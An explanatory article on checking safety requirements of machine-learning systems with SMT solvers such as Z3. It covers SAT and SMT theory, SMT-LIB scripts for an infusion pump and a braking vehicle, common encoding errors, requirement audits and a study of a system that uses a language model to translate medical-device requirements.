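# Checking safety requirements for machine-learning systems with SMT solvers such as Z3

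## What an SMT solver can prove about a learned system

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether a set of constraints over numbers, bits, strings or other data can all hold at once. Engineers have used these solvers for decades to verify software and hardware, and researchers now also apply them to systems that contain a trained model, such as a neural network that advises a pilot or proposes a drug dose. Once someone has written the model and the safety requirement as constraints, a solver can search for a case in which the model breaks the requirement. If no such case exists, the solver can often prove that.

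The best-known solver is Z3. Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner recall in Microsoft Research's *The inner magic behind the Z3 theorem prover* that they began work on it in 2006 for use in proving programs correct and in dynamic symbolic execution. In dynamic symbolic execution, a tool records the path a program takes as a formula, then solves for inputs that would send the program down a different path. ETAPS (2018), a group of European software conferences, gave their 2008 paper on Z3 a Test of Time award and described Z3 as the default SMT solver in research projects worldwide.

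### Satisfiability and theories

The simplest version of the problem is propositional satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT formula joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the task is to find values that make the whole formula true. The formula "(p or q) and not p" is satisfiable because it is true when p is false and q is true. Adding "and not q" makes it unsatisfiable. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments of values, and no known method is fast on every formula, but solvers can handle many of the formulas that arise in practice. *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories* (Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli, 2006) reports that solvers could already decide industrial problems with tens of thousands of variables and millions of clauses.

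A dose limit is hard to express with only true/false variables. "The rate is at most 10 millilitres an hour" is true or false, but the number that determines which also determines whether other statements about the rate are true. A theory connects these statements. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a handbook chapter by Barrett and Tinelli, defines a theory as a class of permitted interpretations for a set of symbols. A formula is satisfiable in the theory if at least one permitted interpretation makes it true. For example, "x > 4 and x < 0" could be true if > and < could mean anything, but it cannot be true in arithmetic, which fixes their meanings.

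Z3 has theories of real numbers, integers and bit-vectors (fixed-length sequences of bits, like those a processor uses for whole numbers). It also handles text strings and floating point, the rounded number format neural networks normally use. *Programming Z3* (Bjørner, 2022) lists both among the solver's developments.

Picking the wrong theory can produce a proof of something false. Microsoft's *Arithmetic*, a chapter of the Z3 guide, warns users not to confuse Z3's mathematical integers and reals with the numbers inside a machine. De Moura and Bjørner's article *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2011) gives the example of a binary search, which finds the middle of part of an array by adding the lowest and highest index and halving the sum. Over the mathematical integers, the middle always lies inside the array. On a 32-bit machine, two indices of 2³⁰ add up to 2³¹, which is one more than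 the largest number that fits, so the machine treats the result as −2³¹. The program then tries to read an array position that does not exist. An analysis over bit-vectors finds this bug, but one over the integers would prove the same line safe.

### Sat, unsat, unknown

A solver returns one of three answers: "sat" (some case satisfies all the constraints), "unsat" (none does) or "unknown" (the solver could not decide). The constraints below come from de Moura's *Z3 API in Python*, a tutorial for programmers:

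```
x > 2,  y < 10,  x + 2y = 7        (x and y integers)
sat, for instance with x = 7, y = 0

x > 4,  x < 0                      (x real)
unsat

2^x = 3                            (x real)
unknown
```

The last equation has a solution, roughly 1.585, so "unknown" does not indicate whether the constraints have a solution. Z3 has methods for polynomials, but an expression with a variable in the exponent is not a polynomial.

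How often the solver returns "unknown" depends heavily on the arithmetic in the constraints. Constraints are linear if they only add variables together and multiply them by fixed numbers. According to lecture slides from the Z3 project, solving a list of linear constraints over the reals is in P, the class of problems with reasonably fast general methods, while the same problem over the integers is NP-complete, as hard as SAT. If the constraints multiply variables by one another, the integer problem becomes undecidable, meaning no program can return a correct "sat" or "unsat" for every input. For reals, Microsoft calls the problem "very expensive" and warns that Z3 may return "unknown" or keep running. Many neural networks can be encoded without such products because their building block, the ReLU function max(0, z), is linear on each side of zero.

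A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it decides every question of the kind it accepts. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound.

A more realistic example is a verifier that tracks only the range in which each value lies. If x lies between 0 and 10 and a program computes x − x, the result is always 0, but subtracting one range from the other gives anything from −10 to 10. The verifier is sound because its range contains every true value, but incomplete because it cannot prove that the result stays below 1. Z3 is complete for linear arithmetic in principle, though a large problem may take too long to solve in practice.

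### Proof by refutation

A safety requirement is a claim about all cases, whereas a solver searches for one. Negation connects the two: a statement holds in every case exactly when its negation holds in none. Microsoft's *Propositional Logic* proves in this way that if p implies q and q implies r, then p implies r. To prove a requirement R under assumptions A, a user gives the solver

A and not R

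If the solver returns "unsat", the requirement R holds in every case that the assumptions A allow. If it returns "sat", it also gives values for a counterexample, a concrete case in which A holds and R fails.

Imagine a hospital pump that delivers a painkiller. A trained model sets the rate r, in millilitres an hour, from the patient's weight w in kilograms and a pain score s between 0 and 10. To keep the arithmetic visible, let the model be a single weighted sum whose two weights come from training:

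r = 0.05w + 0.5s

The requirement is that r never exceeds 10. If patients weigh between 40 and 120 kilograms, a solver searching for a case with r > 10 returns "sat", because a patient of 120 kilograms with a pain score of 10 would get 11 millilitres an hour. If the weights are restricted to at most 100 kilograms, the largest possible rate is 5 + 5 = 10, and the solver returns "unsat". This proves that the requirement holds for every weight and score in the permitted ranges, including fractions. The proof does not cover a patient of 110 kilograms, who would get more than 10 millilitres an hour with a high enough pain score.

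If the assumptions contradict each other, the solver returns "unsat" whatever the requirement, because no case satisfies them. Also, failing to prove a requirement does not mean it is false. The tutorial by de Moura defines a function that adds the negated formula to a solver and prints "proved" if the result is "unsat". It prints "failed to prove" if the result is "sat" or "unknown", so the user cannot tell whether there is a counterexample or the solver reached no result.

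Testing, by contrast, runs the system on one chosen case at a time. For the pump with weights up to 120 kilograms, a test with readings drawn evenly from the permitted ranges has a 1 in 40 chance of exceeding the limit, so a hundred such tests would probably expose the fault. Other faults are far harder to find by testing. The same tutorial includes a trick that programmers use to test whether a 32-bit number x is a power of two, which is to check that x is not zero and that x and x − 1 have no 1-bits in common. Without the check for zero, the trick is wrong only when x is zero, which is one of some 4.3 billion possible inputs, and random tests would almost certainly miss it. The solver query covers all of these inputs at once, and it proves the correct version and refutes the faulty one.

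Microsoft Research reports a larger case of the same kind, in which the engineer Andrew Helwer used Z3 to show that updated firewalls for Microsoft's Azure cloud kept the security and availability of the old ones. The check took less than a second, and Helwer estimated that it would otherwise have taken a computer millions of years.

Testing is even weaker for learned systems. A programmer who knows the power-of-two trick would think to try zero, but someone testing a trained network has few such hints about where to look. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) review 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025. They report that interest in formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for guaranteeing a stated property, has grown largely because it is hard to get comprehensive guarantees from testing when models depend on data.

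Anyone can check a counterexample by putting it back into the constraints, but an "unsat" answer leaves nothing to inspect, as Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*. Philipp also found that several solvers, including Z3, sometimes return "unsat" when the constraints can be satisfied.

### How the search works

Trying all 2ⁿ assignments is impractical for a large formula, so solvers combine guessing with deduction. Most build on DPLL, a method from the early 1960s named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. The solver guesses a value for one variable and works out which other values that guess forces. If it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and tries the opposite value.

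Modern solvers extend DPLL with conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). After a contradiction, the solver traces which guesses caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination, which can eliminate a whole class of dead ends. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues give a small example with three guesses, in which the middle one plays no part in the contradiction. Plain DPLL would reverse only the last guess and keep the middle one. A solver with clause learning drops the middle guess, keeps the first and concludes that the last must be false.

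Numbers come in through a separate component, the theory solver. The article *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* shows the cooperation on the formula "not (a ≥ 3), and (a ≥ 3 or a ≥ 5)", where a is a number:

1. The solver replaces a ≥ 3 by a true/false variable p and a ≥ 5 by q. The formula becomes "not p, and (p or q)".
2. The SAT search finds an assignment that works: p false, q true.
3. The arithmetic solver translates this back. The number a would have to be below 3 and also at least 5, which is impossible.
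4. The arithmetic solver returns a lemma that holds for every number: "a ≥ 3, or not a ≥ 5". In true/false terms, that is "p or not q".
5. The SAT search runs again with the lemma added. No assignment remains, so the answer is "unsat".

If the theory solver always gives an answer, this loop must end, because a formula contains only finitely many comparisons, such as a ≥ 3, and the solver can build only finitely many lemmas from them.

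Nieuwenhuis and colleagues call their version of the design DPLL(T), with T for theory. A general search engine guesses which comparisons are true, and developers plug in a solver for whichever theory they need. The theory solver only has to judge whether a list of comparisons can all hold together, because the search engine handles every "or". It can start before the search has guessed a truth value for every comparison. Bjørner and Nachmanson, in *Navigating the Universe of Z3 Theory Solvers*, use the formula "(x > 0 or y > 0) and x + y < 0". As soon as the search guesses x > 0, the arithmetic solver can deduce that y > 0 is false, which saves a guess. For linear constraints over the reals, Z3 uses a form of the simplex method from linear programming. It rewrites bit-vectors bit by bit into an ordinary SAT problem.

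### Rules, model and single outputs

A claim that the hospital pump is "verified" could concern its rules, its model or one particular dose. Add a sensor for the breathing rate b, in breaths a minute, and suppose the hospital has three rules:

- the rate r is at most 10;
- if b is below 8, then r is 0, because the drug can suppress breathing;
- if the pain score s is 7 or more, then r is at least 2.

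Checking the rules does not involve the model. For a patient with b = 6 and s = 9, a solver asked for a rate that satisfies all three rules returns "unsat", because r would have to be both 0 and at least 2. Clinicians have to decide which rule to relax, since further training would not have removed the conflict. Even a consistent set of rules may be medically wrong, and a solver cannot determine whether 10 millilitres an hour is the right limit for this drug. Philipp's system otherwise relies on machine checking throughout, but a human still reviews whether each specification expresses what its writers meant.

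The solver checks the model as a function from readings to rates. For patients between 40 and 100 kilograms, it can prove that the weighted sum stays within the limit of 10, but this proof does not cover the breathing rule. The weighted sum breaks that rule for every such patient with b below 8, because b does not appear in the formula and the rate never falls below 0.05 × 40 = 2.

Real networks are far larger, but the question has the same form. *Verification of the learned model* explains that verification tools for neural networks typically accept a property, stated as a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs, and return a counterexample if it fails. Developers can then use the counterexamples to retrain the network. Grese and Pasareanu caution that a common kind of proof, which shows that a network's answer stays the same under small changes to an input, covers only small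 regions around individual points.

Checking only a single output against the three rules takes almost no time, and it works even if the model is too large to analyse or its maker keeps it secret. Suppose a patient weighs 80 kilograms, has a pain score of 4 and takes 14 breaths a minute, and the model proposes 6 millilitres an hour. This dose passes. Ten minutes later the patient's breathing falls to 7 breaths a minute, and the model, which has no access to the breathing rate b, proposes 6 again. This time the check fails, and the pump can withhold the dose.

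A proof that the model meets a requirement would also show that each output meets it, provided the readings stay inside the assumed ranges. Any number of acceptable doses would not prove that the next one will be acceptable. Newcomb and Ochoa therefore list runtime verification, which monitors a system as it operates, and shielding, which stops unsafe actions before they take effect, as families of methods separate from SMT-based verification of the model.

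## Writing a safety requirement in SMT-LIB

Engineers give requirements to a solver in SMT-LIB, the standard language for SMT solvers. Research groups founded the SMT-LIB initiative in 2003 to agree on a common language and collect test problems. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2024) reports that the great majority of current solvers accept the language, so a user can run the same file through Z3 and a second solver to compare the answers. Every expression goes in parentheses with the operator first, as in the programming language Lisp, so 0.5v becomes `(* 0.5 v)`. The designers chose this form to be easy for programs to parse rather than for people to read.

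### From a sentence to a query

Suppose a learned planner picks the speed v of a driverless vehicle, from 0 to 20 m/s (72 km/h). When an obstacle appears, the vehicle keeps its speed for a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 5 m/s². It covers 0.5v metres before braking and v²/(2 × 5) metres while braking, so its stopping distance is 0.5v + v²/10. The safety requirement is that the vehicle can stop within 50 metres.

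1. Name each variable, with its type and unit. Here v is a real number in metres a second.
2. State the domain limits, 0 ≤ v ≤ 20.
3. Write the requirement, usually as "if P then Q". P is "the speed lies within its limits" and Q is "the stopping distance is at most 50 metres".
4. Negate it. "If P then Q" fails only when P holds and Q does not, so the query is "P and not Q".
5. Choose a logic, which tells the solver what kinds of constraints to expect. The term v² multiplies a variable by itself, so this query needs nonlinear arithmetic over the reals, called QF_NRA.
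6. Run the query.
7. Read the answer. "Unsat" proves the requirement, "sat" comes with a speed that breaks it, and "unknown" settles nothing.

The script below checks a gap of 50 metres and then one of 48 metres. Comments start with a semicolon and give the units and the solver's answers.

```
(set-option :produce-models true)
(set-option :produce-unsat-cores true)
(set-logic QF_NRA)

(declare-const v Real)                       ; speed, m/s
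(define-fun stop ((s Real)) Real             ; stopping distance, m
  (+ (* 0.5 s) (/ (* s s) 10.0)))

(assert (! (>= v 0.0)  :named speed-min))
(assert (! (<= v 20.0) :named speed-max))

(push 1)
(assert (! (not (<= (stop v) 50.0)) :named beyond-50))
(check-sat)                                  ; unsat
(get-unsat-core)                             ; all three labels
(pop 1)

(push 1)
(assert (! (not (<= (stop v) 48.0)) :named beyond-48))
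(check-sat)                                  ; sat
(get-model)                                  ; for instance v = 20.0
(pop 1)
```

At 20 metres a second the vehicle needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres to stop, which just fits within the larger gap. For the smaller gap, every speed above about 19.55 is a counterexample, and the solver may return any of them. The engineers could cap the speed at 19.5, which gives a stopping distance of 47.8 metres, or require a longer gap.

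The script does not model the planner. The query covers every speed from 0 to 20, so the proof holds for any planner that keeps the speed in that range, however it was trained. Someone still has to ensure that the planner does this and that the vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² or better.

### What the commands do

`set-logic` names the logic. The two `set-option` lines have to come before it because they switch on models and unsat cores, which are off by default.

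`declare-const` introduces a symbol with a type but no value, and the solver looks for one. `define-fun` names an expression, so `(stop v)` is shorthand for the whole formula with `v` in place of `s`. `assert` adds a constraint. `check-sat` makes the solver check whether all the current constraints can be true at once.

`push` opens a new level of constraints, and `pop` deletes the newest level with everything in it. The speed limits are on the bottom level, so both queries use them. Without the `push` and `pop` lines, the constraint about 50 metres would still apply during the second query, and the solver would return "unsat" for 48 metres too, apparently proving a false claim.

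After "sat", `get-model` prints a value for each declared symbol. After "unsat", `get-unsat-core` prints an unsat core, a subset of the constraints that cannot all hold together. In this example, the core must contain all three labels. The lower speed limit is needed even though no planner would choose a negative speed, because the formula gives a stopping distance of 75 metres for −30 metres a second, and the solver would return "sat" without that limit. A core lists only constraints that have a `:named` label, so an unlabelled assumption can contribute to a contradiction without appearing in the core.

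Barrett and colleagues also specify when a script may use each command. After a new `assert` or a `pop`, the script can no longer retrieve the last model or core, so it has to print it first. `get-model` can still print values after "unknown", but the standard requires them to satisfy the constraints only after "sat". A script that prints a model without checking the answer may therefore present an ordinary safe speed as a counterexample. The command `(get-info :reason-unknown)` can explain why the solver returned "unknown", such as running out of memory.

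### The same proof with linear arithmetic

The nonlinear term v² makes this query more expensive than it needs to be. Since v is at least 0 and at most 20, multiplying v ≤ 20 by v gives v² ≤ 20v. Replacing v² by this upper bound turns the stopping distance into at most 0.5v + 2v = 2.5v, which is at most 50. In the script, a new variable q stands for v²:

```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const v Real)                       ; speed, m/s
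(declare-const q Real)                       ; stands for v*v
(assert (<= 0.0 v 20.0))
(assert (<= q (* 20.0 v)))
(assert (not (<= (+ (* 0.5 v) (* 0.1 q)) 50.0)))
(check-sat)                                  ; unsat
```

The linear query requires only that q be at most 20v, not that it be a square, so it includes every real case and many impossible ones. If none of them breaks the requirement, no real case does either, so an "unsat" result also holds for the original problem.

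A "sat" result may not hold for the original formula. For a gap of 48 metres, the solver could return v = 19.4 and q = 388, which gives a stopping distance of 48.5 metres. But the true square of 19.4 is 376.36, so the vehicle stops in 47.3 metres, within the gap. The user has to put the speed back into the original formula to check whether a counterexample is genuine.

A tighter bound removes most of these false alarms. Between 19 and 20, the straight line through the two endpoints gives v² ≤ 39v − 380. With that bound, the linear query reports violations only above 19.545 metres a second, close to the true threshold of 19.551. With the bound 20v, it would report them from 19.2 upwards. A user can cover the whole range by dividing it into short pieces, bounding v² in the same way on each, and running one linear query per piece.

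### Choosing a logic

SMT-LIB's *Logics* lists the abbreviations used in the names. QF means quantifier-free, so the constraints may not contain "for all" or "there exists". L and N stand for linear and nonlinear, RA for real arithmetic, BV for bit-vectors and FP for floating point. All four logics in the table are decidable, unlike logics that allow integer variables to be multiplied together.

| Logic | What it can express | Where the cost comes from |
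|---|---|---|
| QF_LRA | Linear inequalities over the reals, joined by "and", "or" and "not" | Many combinations of "or" |
| QF_NRA | The same, plus products of variables such as v² | Number of variables and degree of the polynomials |
| QF_BV | Fixed-width machine integers, including overflow | Wide vectors and multiplication |
| QF_FP | Floating-point numbers, including rounding and infinities | The bit-level detail of each rounded operation |

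A solver may fail to finish even when a problem is decidable. Tarski proved that a program can decide every formula about polynomials over the reals, but Z3 can still fail on them. According to Microsoft, Z3 combines several partial methods, including cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which divides the space of possible values into regions where each polynomial keeps the same sign. In the worst case, that method's running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. This growth is not an obstacle for a requirement with one variable, but it might be for one that multiplies dozens of sensor readings together.

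*Nonlinear Arithmetic with SMTLIB Division is Undecidable* (Jovanović, 2026) shows that NRA, the logic that adds "for all" to QF_NRA, is undecidable because of division by zero. SMT-LIB lets x/0 have any value. A formula can therefore require x/0 to be 0 for every x from 0 up to but not including 1, and (x + 1)/0 to equal x/0 + 1 for every x. These requirements force x/0 to be x rounded down. A number a is then an integer exactly when a/0 = a, so formulas can express integer problems that no program can decide in general. The construction depends on "for all", so it does not apply to QF_NRA.

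Real arithmetic describes the physics of braking, but the controller calculates with fixed-width integers, which can overflow. For example, a 16-bit controller that stores speed in centimetres a second might hold 2,000 at full speed. The square of that is 4,000,000, but the largest number that fits in 16 bits is 65,535. The result wraps round to 2,304, and the controller calculates a braking distance of 2 centimetres instead of 40 metres. A query in QF_BV can find this fault, while one in QF_NRA would miss it and prove the formula correct.

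Translating bit-vector constraints into SAT can produce enormous formulas. In *Efficiently Solving Bit-Vector Problems Using Model Checkers*, Fröhlich, Kovásznai and Biere give a 225-byte SMT-LIB script that adds and shifts million-bit vectors and takes up 843 megabytes when translated into SAT clauses. The script can be this short because SMT-LIB writes the width as a number, so a few digits can describe a huge vector. Kovásznai, Fröhlich and Biere prove in *On the Complexity of Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoded Bit-Width* (2012) that this makes the problem NExpTime-complete, which is provably harder than SAT. In *Complexity of Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoded Bit-Width* (2012), they classify the problem as NP-complete, the same class as SAT, if the length of the input grows in step with the width. Controllers with 16 or 32 bits are far from the million-bit case, though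 long chains of multiplications can still be slow.

QF_FP follows the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic. In ordinary double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly larger than 0.3, so a limit that holds exactly in the reals can fail in the program. Modelling this rounding precisely makes problems harder to solve. *Competition results for the QF_FP logic in the Single Query Track* (2025), from SMT-COMP, the yearly competition of SMT solvers, show that the best solver, Bitwuzla, decided 255 of 275 problems with 20 minutes allowed for each, and ran out of time on the other 20. The solver COLIBRI decided 232, but used only about 1,700 seconds of processor time in total, compared with about 12,500 for Bitwuzla.

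A user can also write `(set-logic ALL)`, which selects the most general logic the solver supports. *SMT Theories*, part of the documentation for the solver cvc5, recommends naming the most specific logic possible, because developers often tune their search methods to particular logics. For the braking example, that would mean trying QF_LRA with a bound on v² first, moving to QF_NRA if the bound is too loose, and using QF_BV or QF_FP to check the code that computes the distance.

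### Common errors

Confusing "less than" with "at most" can hide a violation. If the vehicle has to stop before it touches an obstacle 50 metres away, its stopping distance must be less than 50 metres, and the negation of that requirement is "at least 50". A user who writes "more than 50" gets `unsat` and misses the one bad speed, 20 metres a second, at which the vehicle just reaches the obstacle. The scripts above avoid this error because they state the requirement itself and put `not` in front. A wrong domain limit can hide the same violation, since writing v < 20 for a planner that can choose exactly 20 removes that speed from the search.

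Mixed units are more dangerous because the solver cannot detect them. If a map supplies the gap in feet and the script reads 50 feet as 50 metres, the query still returns "unsat". The vehicle really has about 15 metres, and it can stop in that distance only from speeds up to about 10 metres a second. Both numbers have the type `Real`, so no rule of the language forbids comparing them. Defining `Metres` as another name for `Real` with `define-sort` does not help, since the solver treats the new name as an abbreviation. A datatype does help, because it creates a distinct type:

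```
(declare-datatype Metres ((metres (in-metres Real))))
(declare-datatype Feet   ((feet   (in-feet Real))))
```

The solver must now reject a direct comparison between a value in metres and one in feet. To do arithmetic, the user extracts the number with `in-metres` or `in-feet`, which at least makes the unit visible. These declarations need a logic that includes datatypes, such as `ALL`.

Contradictory assumptions make every requirement provable. Suppose an engineer adds a motorway mode with v ≥ 25 and forgets to remove v ≤ 20. The solver then returns "unsat" for a gap of 50 metres, 5 metres or zero. The unsat core can reveal the mistake if it contains only the two speed limits and not the negated requirement. A more direct test is to run `check-sat` on the assumptions alone, which must return "sat".

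Division by a variable can produce false alarms. For example, a rule might require the gap divided by the speed v to be at least 2 seconds. When the vehicle is stationary, v is 0, and SMT-LIB lets division by zero take any value. The solver may set the quotient to −1 and report that the parked vehicle breaks the rule. These false alarms do not lead to false proofs, because "unsat" means that no choice of value gives a violation. Writing the rule as "the gap is at least 2v" removes the division.

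### What the standard fixes and what it leaves open

Version 2.6 of the SMT-LIB standard, which first appeared in 2017, defines sorts (its word for types), theories, logics and scripts. Examples of sorts are `Bool`, `Int`, `Real`, `(_ BitVec 32)` and `(Array Int Real)`, an array with integer positions and real entries. A formula is an expression of sort `Bool`. A logic combines one or more theories with a restriction on which formulas a script may contain. QF_LRA, for instance, uses the theory of real numbers but forbids products of two variables.

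The main addition in SMT-LIB 2.6 was datatypes, which let a user list the possible forms of a value. For example, `(declare-datatype Road ((dry) (wet)))` declares a road surface that is either dry or wet. If the vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² on a dry road but 2.5 m/s² on a wet one, its stopping distance from 20 m/s rises from 50 to 90 metres. If the surface is left unspecified, the solver will find the wet road as a counterexample. A datatype can also refer to itself, which is how users define lists and trees in SMT-LIB.

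The standard fixes the syntax, the meaning of the theories and the form of the basic answers, but leaves other choices to each solver's developers. A solver can comply without supporting models or unsat cores. After an error, it may stop or continue with the next command. Developers also decide what `ALL` covers, which statistics to report and how to write a proof of "unsat", so a program that checks one solver's proofs may be unable to read another's. Models also lack a complete common format. For its 2026 competition, SMT-COMP had to propose its own rules for some theories, including how a solver should state the value it assigned to a division by zero.

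Version 2.7, the current standard, is backward compatible, so the scripts above remain valid. Tinelli (2025), in *Announcing Version 2.7 of SMT-LIB*, presented it as a step towards version 3. It allows functions that work for any sort, and it adds maps, which are functions that a script can store and pass around like other values. The latest release, by Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli (2026), in *The SMT-LIB Standard*, also lists a smaller change that suits safety queries. The command `check-sat-assuming` tests a condition for one query only, but version 2.6 accepts only a true-or-false symbol or its negation there. In version 2.7 the user can write the violation directly:

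```
(check-sat-assuming ((not (<= (stop v) 50.0))))
```

This replaces the `push`, `assert` and `pop` around each query, so no old violation can remain in force by accident.

Version 3 of SMT-LIB will use a more powerful logic, similar to the logic of proof assistants such as Lean, in which people write proofs for a computer to check. A type will be able to depend on a value, such as the width of a bit-vector. The preliminary proposal from SMT-LIB (2021) also introduces modules, which would let most theories be defined in the language itself instead of in English. The definition of integer division could then state that the divisor must not be zero, and a solver could warn the user when a model breaks that condition. Most of the changes affect how people define theories and logics, and scripts that use the logics of version 2.6 should keep working.

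The coordinators have been working on SMT-LIB 3 for years. In March, Tinelli told a doctoral student who asked about its progress that no official reference existed yet and that a first version should appear within months (Norrman, 2026, *Question about the current state of SMT-LIB 3*). The coordinators provide no reference solver or parser because they want the written standard to be the only authority. Tinelli recommends Dolmen, a program that checks whether a script conforms to the standard.

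Z3 accepts every SMT-LIB 2.6 command in the scripts above, including the datatype declarations. Microsoft advises writing real constants with a decimal point, as in `50.0`, because Z3 does not convert integers to reals automatically.

Support for the newer features is less certain. Z3's *RELEASE NOTES* for version 4.12.3 describe early support for functions that work for any sort, but with Z3's own command `declare-type-var` instead of the `declare-sort-parameter` used in the *Request for feedback on SMT-LIB 2.7 draft*. The notes for version 5.0.0 do not mention SMT-LIB 2.7, but they announce a theory of finite sets, with operations such as `set.size`, that is missing from the SMT-LIB catalogue of theories. A script that uses such extensions may fail in other solvers, which would prevent the engineers from checking Z3's answer with a second solver.

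## Checking the requirements before relying on them

A solver proves the requirement that someone wrote down, which may not be the one they meant. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. If the only written requirement is that the output must be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The hospital pump's dose limit has the same gap, since a pump that never delivers painkiller never exceeds 10 millilitres an hour.

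Amster and colleagues also use 182 short programs whose formal contracts do not match their English descriptions. The program verifier Dafny accepts all 182, as the test set's designers intended, because it checks the code against the contract, not the English description.

A solver can still detect several common defects in a set of requirements before anyone encodes a trained model.

### Four audit queries

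Hall and Eiers (2026) define four queries for checking requirements in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*. They write most requirements as "if P then Q", where P is the trigger. C stands for the domain constraints, which are background facts such as "a flow rate is never negative", and R₁ to Rₙ are the requirements.

| Audit | Query | What "unsat" means |
|---|---|---|
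| Consistency | C and R₁ and … and Rₙ | No state satisfies all the requirements |
| Vacuousness | C and P | The trigger can never occur |
| Violatability | C and P and not Q | The domain constraints alone rule out a violation |
| Redundancy | C and all the other requirements and P and not Q | The other requirements already enforce this one |

Each of the four audits passes if the solver returns "sat", whereas a safety proof requires "unsat". For a requirement without a trigger, such as a fixed limit, the user omits P and skips the vacuousness audit.

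The hospital pump had three rules: the rate r is at most 10, r is 0 if the breathing rate b is below 8, and r is at least 2 if the pain score s is 7 or more. These rules pass the consistency audit because some values, such as b = 14, s = 4 and r = 6, satisfy all three. If another department added a minimum rate of 12, the solver would return "unsat" with the limits of 10 and 12 as the core. A core shows one conflict, but there may be others. *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems (Preliminary Version)* (2015) therefore describes a search for every minimal inconsistent subset, so that engineers can locate each conflict.

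A set of rules passes a consistency check if a single state satisfies all of them, so the check can miss conflicts in other states. The pump rules pass, but they leave no permitted rate for a patient with b = 6 and s = 9. A user can find this conflict by adding two triggers, b < 8 and s ≥ 7, to the full set of rules. A patient can meet both conditions together, but the solver returns "unsat". A set of 39 conditional rules has 741 pairs of triggers to check, which takes little work in linear arithmetic, though some conflicts appear only when three or more triggers hold at once.

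The vacuousness audit finds rules that never apply. Suppose a clinician used to a pain scale of 0 to 100 writes "if s is above 70, call a nurse". The pump's scale ends at 10, so the condition is never true and every pump satisfies the rule, even one that cannot call a nurse.

The violatability check detects when someone has copied a safety limit into the domain constraints. If C already contains r ≤ 10, no state in the domain can break the dose limit, so the safety proof would succeed for any model.

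A rule can be redundant for two different reasons. The rule "if s is at least 9, then r is at least 1" is redundant because an existing rule already requires a rate of 2 for such patients, so deleting the weaker rule changes nothing. The rule "if r is above 12, sound the alarm" is redundant because r is limited to 10. But this rule should be kept, because the alarm is needed if the controller fails to keep r within the limit.

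A stricter vacuousness audit distinguishes the two cases. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) tests each trigger together with all the rules, rather than with the domain constraints alone. The solver returns "unsat" for the alarm rule, because the other rules make its trigger impossible, and "sat" for the rule about high pain scores.

### Sentences with more than one reading

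The audits take the formulas as given, but one sentence can often become several formulas. "The temperature must be within 33 to 40 °C" might or might not allow exactly 33 and exactly 40. To compare two versions, a user asks the solver for a case that one allows and the other forbids, and then swaps them:

```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const t Real)                       ; temperature, Celsius
(define-fun closed () Bool (and (<= 33.0 t) (<= t 40.0)))
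(define-fun open   () Bool (and (< 33.0 t) (< t 40.0)))

(push 1)
(assert (and closed (not open)))
(check-sat)                                  ; sat: t = 33.0 or t = 40.0
(pop 1)

(push 1)
(assert (and open (not closed)))
(check-sat)                                  ; unsat
(pop 1)
```

If both queries return "unsat", the two formulas are equivalent within the domain. Here the first returns "sat", and the solver gives 33 degrees as a temperature on which the two versions disagree. Someone who has never seen SMT-LIB can then say whether the machine should accept that temperature.

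Hall and Eiers automate this test with a language model. The model translates each sentence five times independently, with a setting that makes its output vary, and the solver compares every pair of translations. If any pair differs, they call the sentence ambiguity-sensitive. The model then rewrites the sentence using the cases on which the translations differ, and the process repeats until all translations agree.

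### The VERIMED study

Hall and Eiers built the audits and the ambiguity test into VERIMED, a system that translates requirements for medical devices into SMT-LIB and checks them with Z3, much as Amazon does for written policies. VERIMED uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model. They tested the system on 64 requirements from *The Hemodialysis Machine Case Study* (Mashkoor, 2016), which describes a machine that pumps a patient's blood through a filter and back. The description was written as a shared exercise for researchers in formal methods. The model had to use linear real arithmetic and a fixed list of 85 variables, such as the blood flow and whether the alarm is on, so that its formulas could be combined.

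Z3 accepted the model's first attempt. The 64 formulas were consistent, none of the 39 conditional requirements was vacuous, and each requirement could be violated within the domain constraints. The redundancy audit flagged 2 requirements and the ambiguity test flagged 12.

Hall and Eiers also inserted 256 faults, four for each requirement, based on the kinds of failure in US reports about dialysis machines. VERIMED detected 249 of them (97.3%) by comparing each faulty formula with the original, which an engineer checking a new document does not have. In a separate test with 64 faulty sentences, the comparison detected 63. Every faulty set of requirements remained consistent, so the consistency audit alone would have detected none. One of these faults reversed the response to dialysis fluid colder than 33 °C, so the machine was no longer supposed to disconnect the filter and sound an alarm.

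The more interesting of the two redundancies concerns the venous pressure p, measured where blood returns to the patient. With L for the lower pressure limit, the two requirements involved are roughly:

```
alarm rule:      if p < L, stop the blood pump and sound the alarm
distance rule:   p - L >= 22.5      (millimetres of mercury)
```

If p is always at least 22.5 above L, it can never fall below L, so the alarm rule can never trigger. The redundancy audit then returns "unsat" with the distance rule in the core.

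Mashkoor's description suggests that the distance rule means something else. During treatment, the machine raises the lower limit towards the current pressure every five minutes, by up to 2.5 millimetres of mercury, but always keeps it at least 22.5 away. On this reading, the rule restricts how far the machine may move its own alarm threshold, and the patient's pressure can still drop. An engineer who deleted the "redundant" rule would remove the machine's response to low venous pressure. Keeping both formulas is no safer, because they make p < L impossible, so a solver would prove any claim about what happens when p < L, including that the blood pump speeds up.

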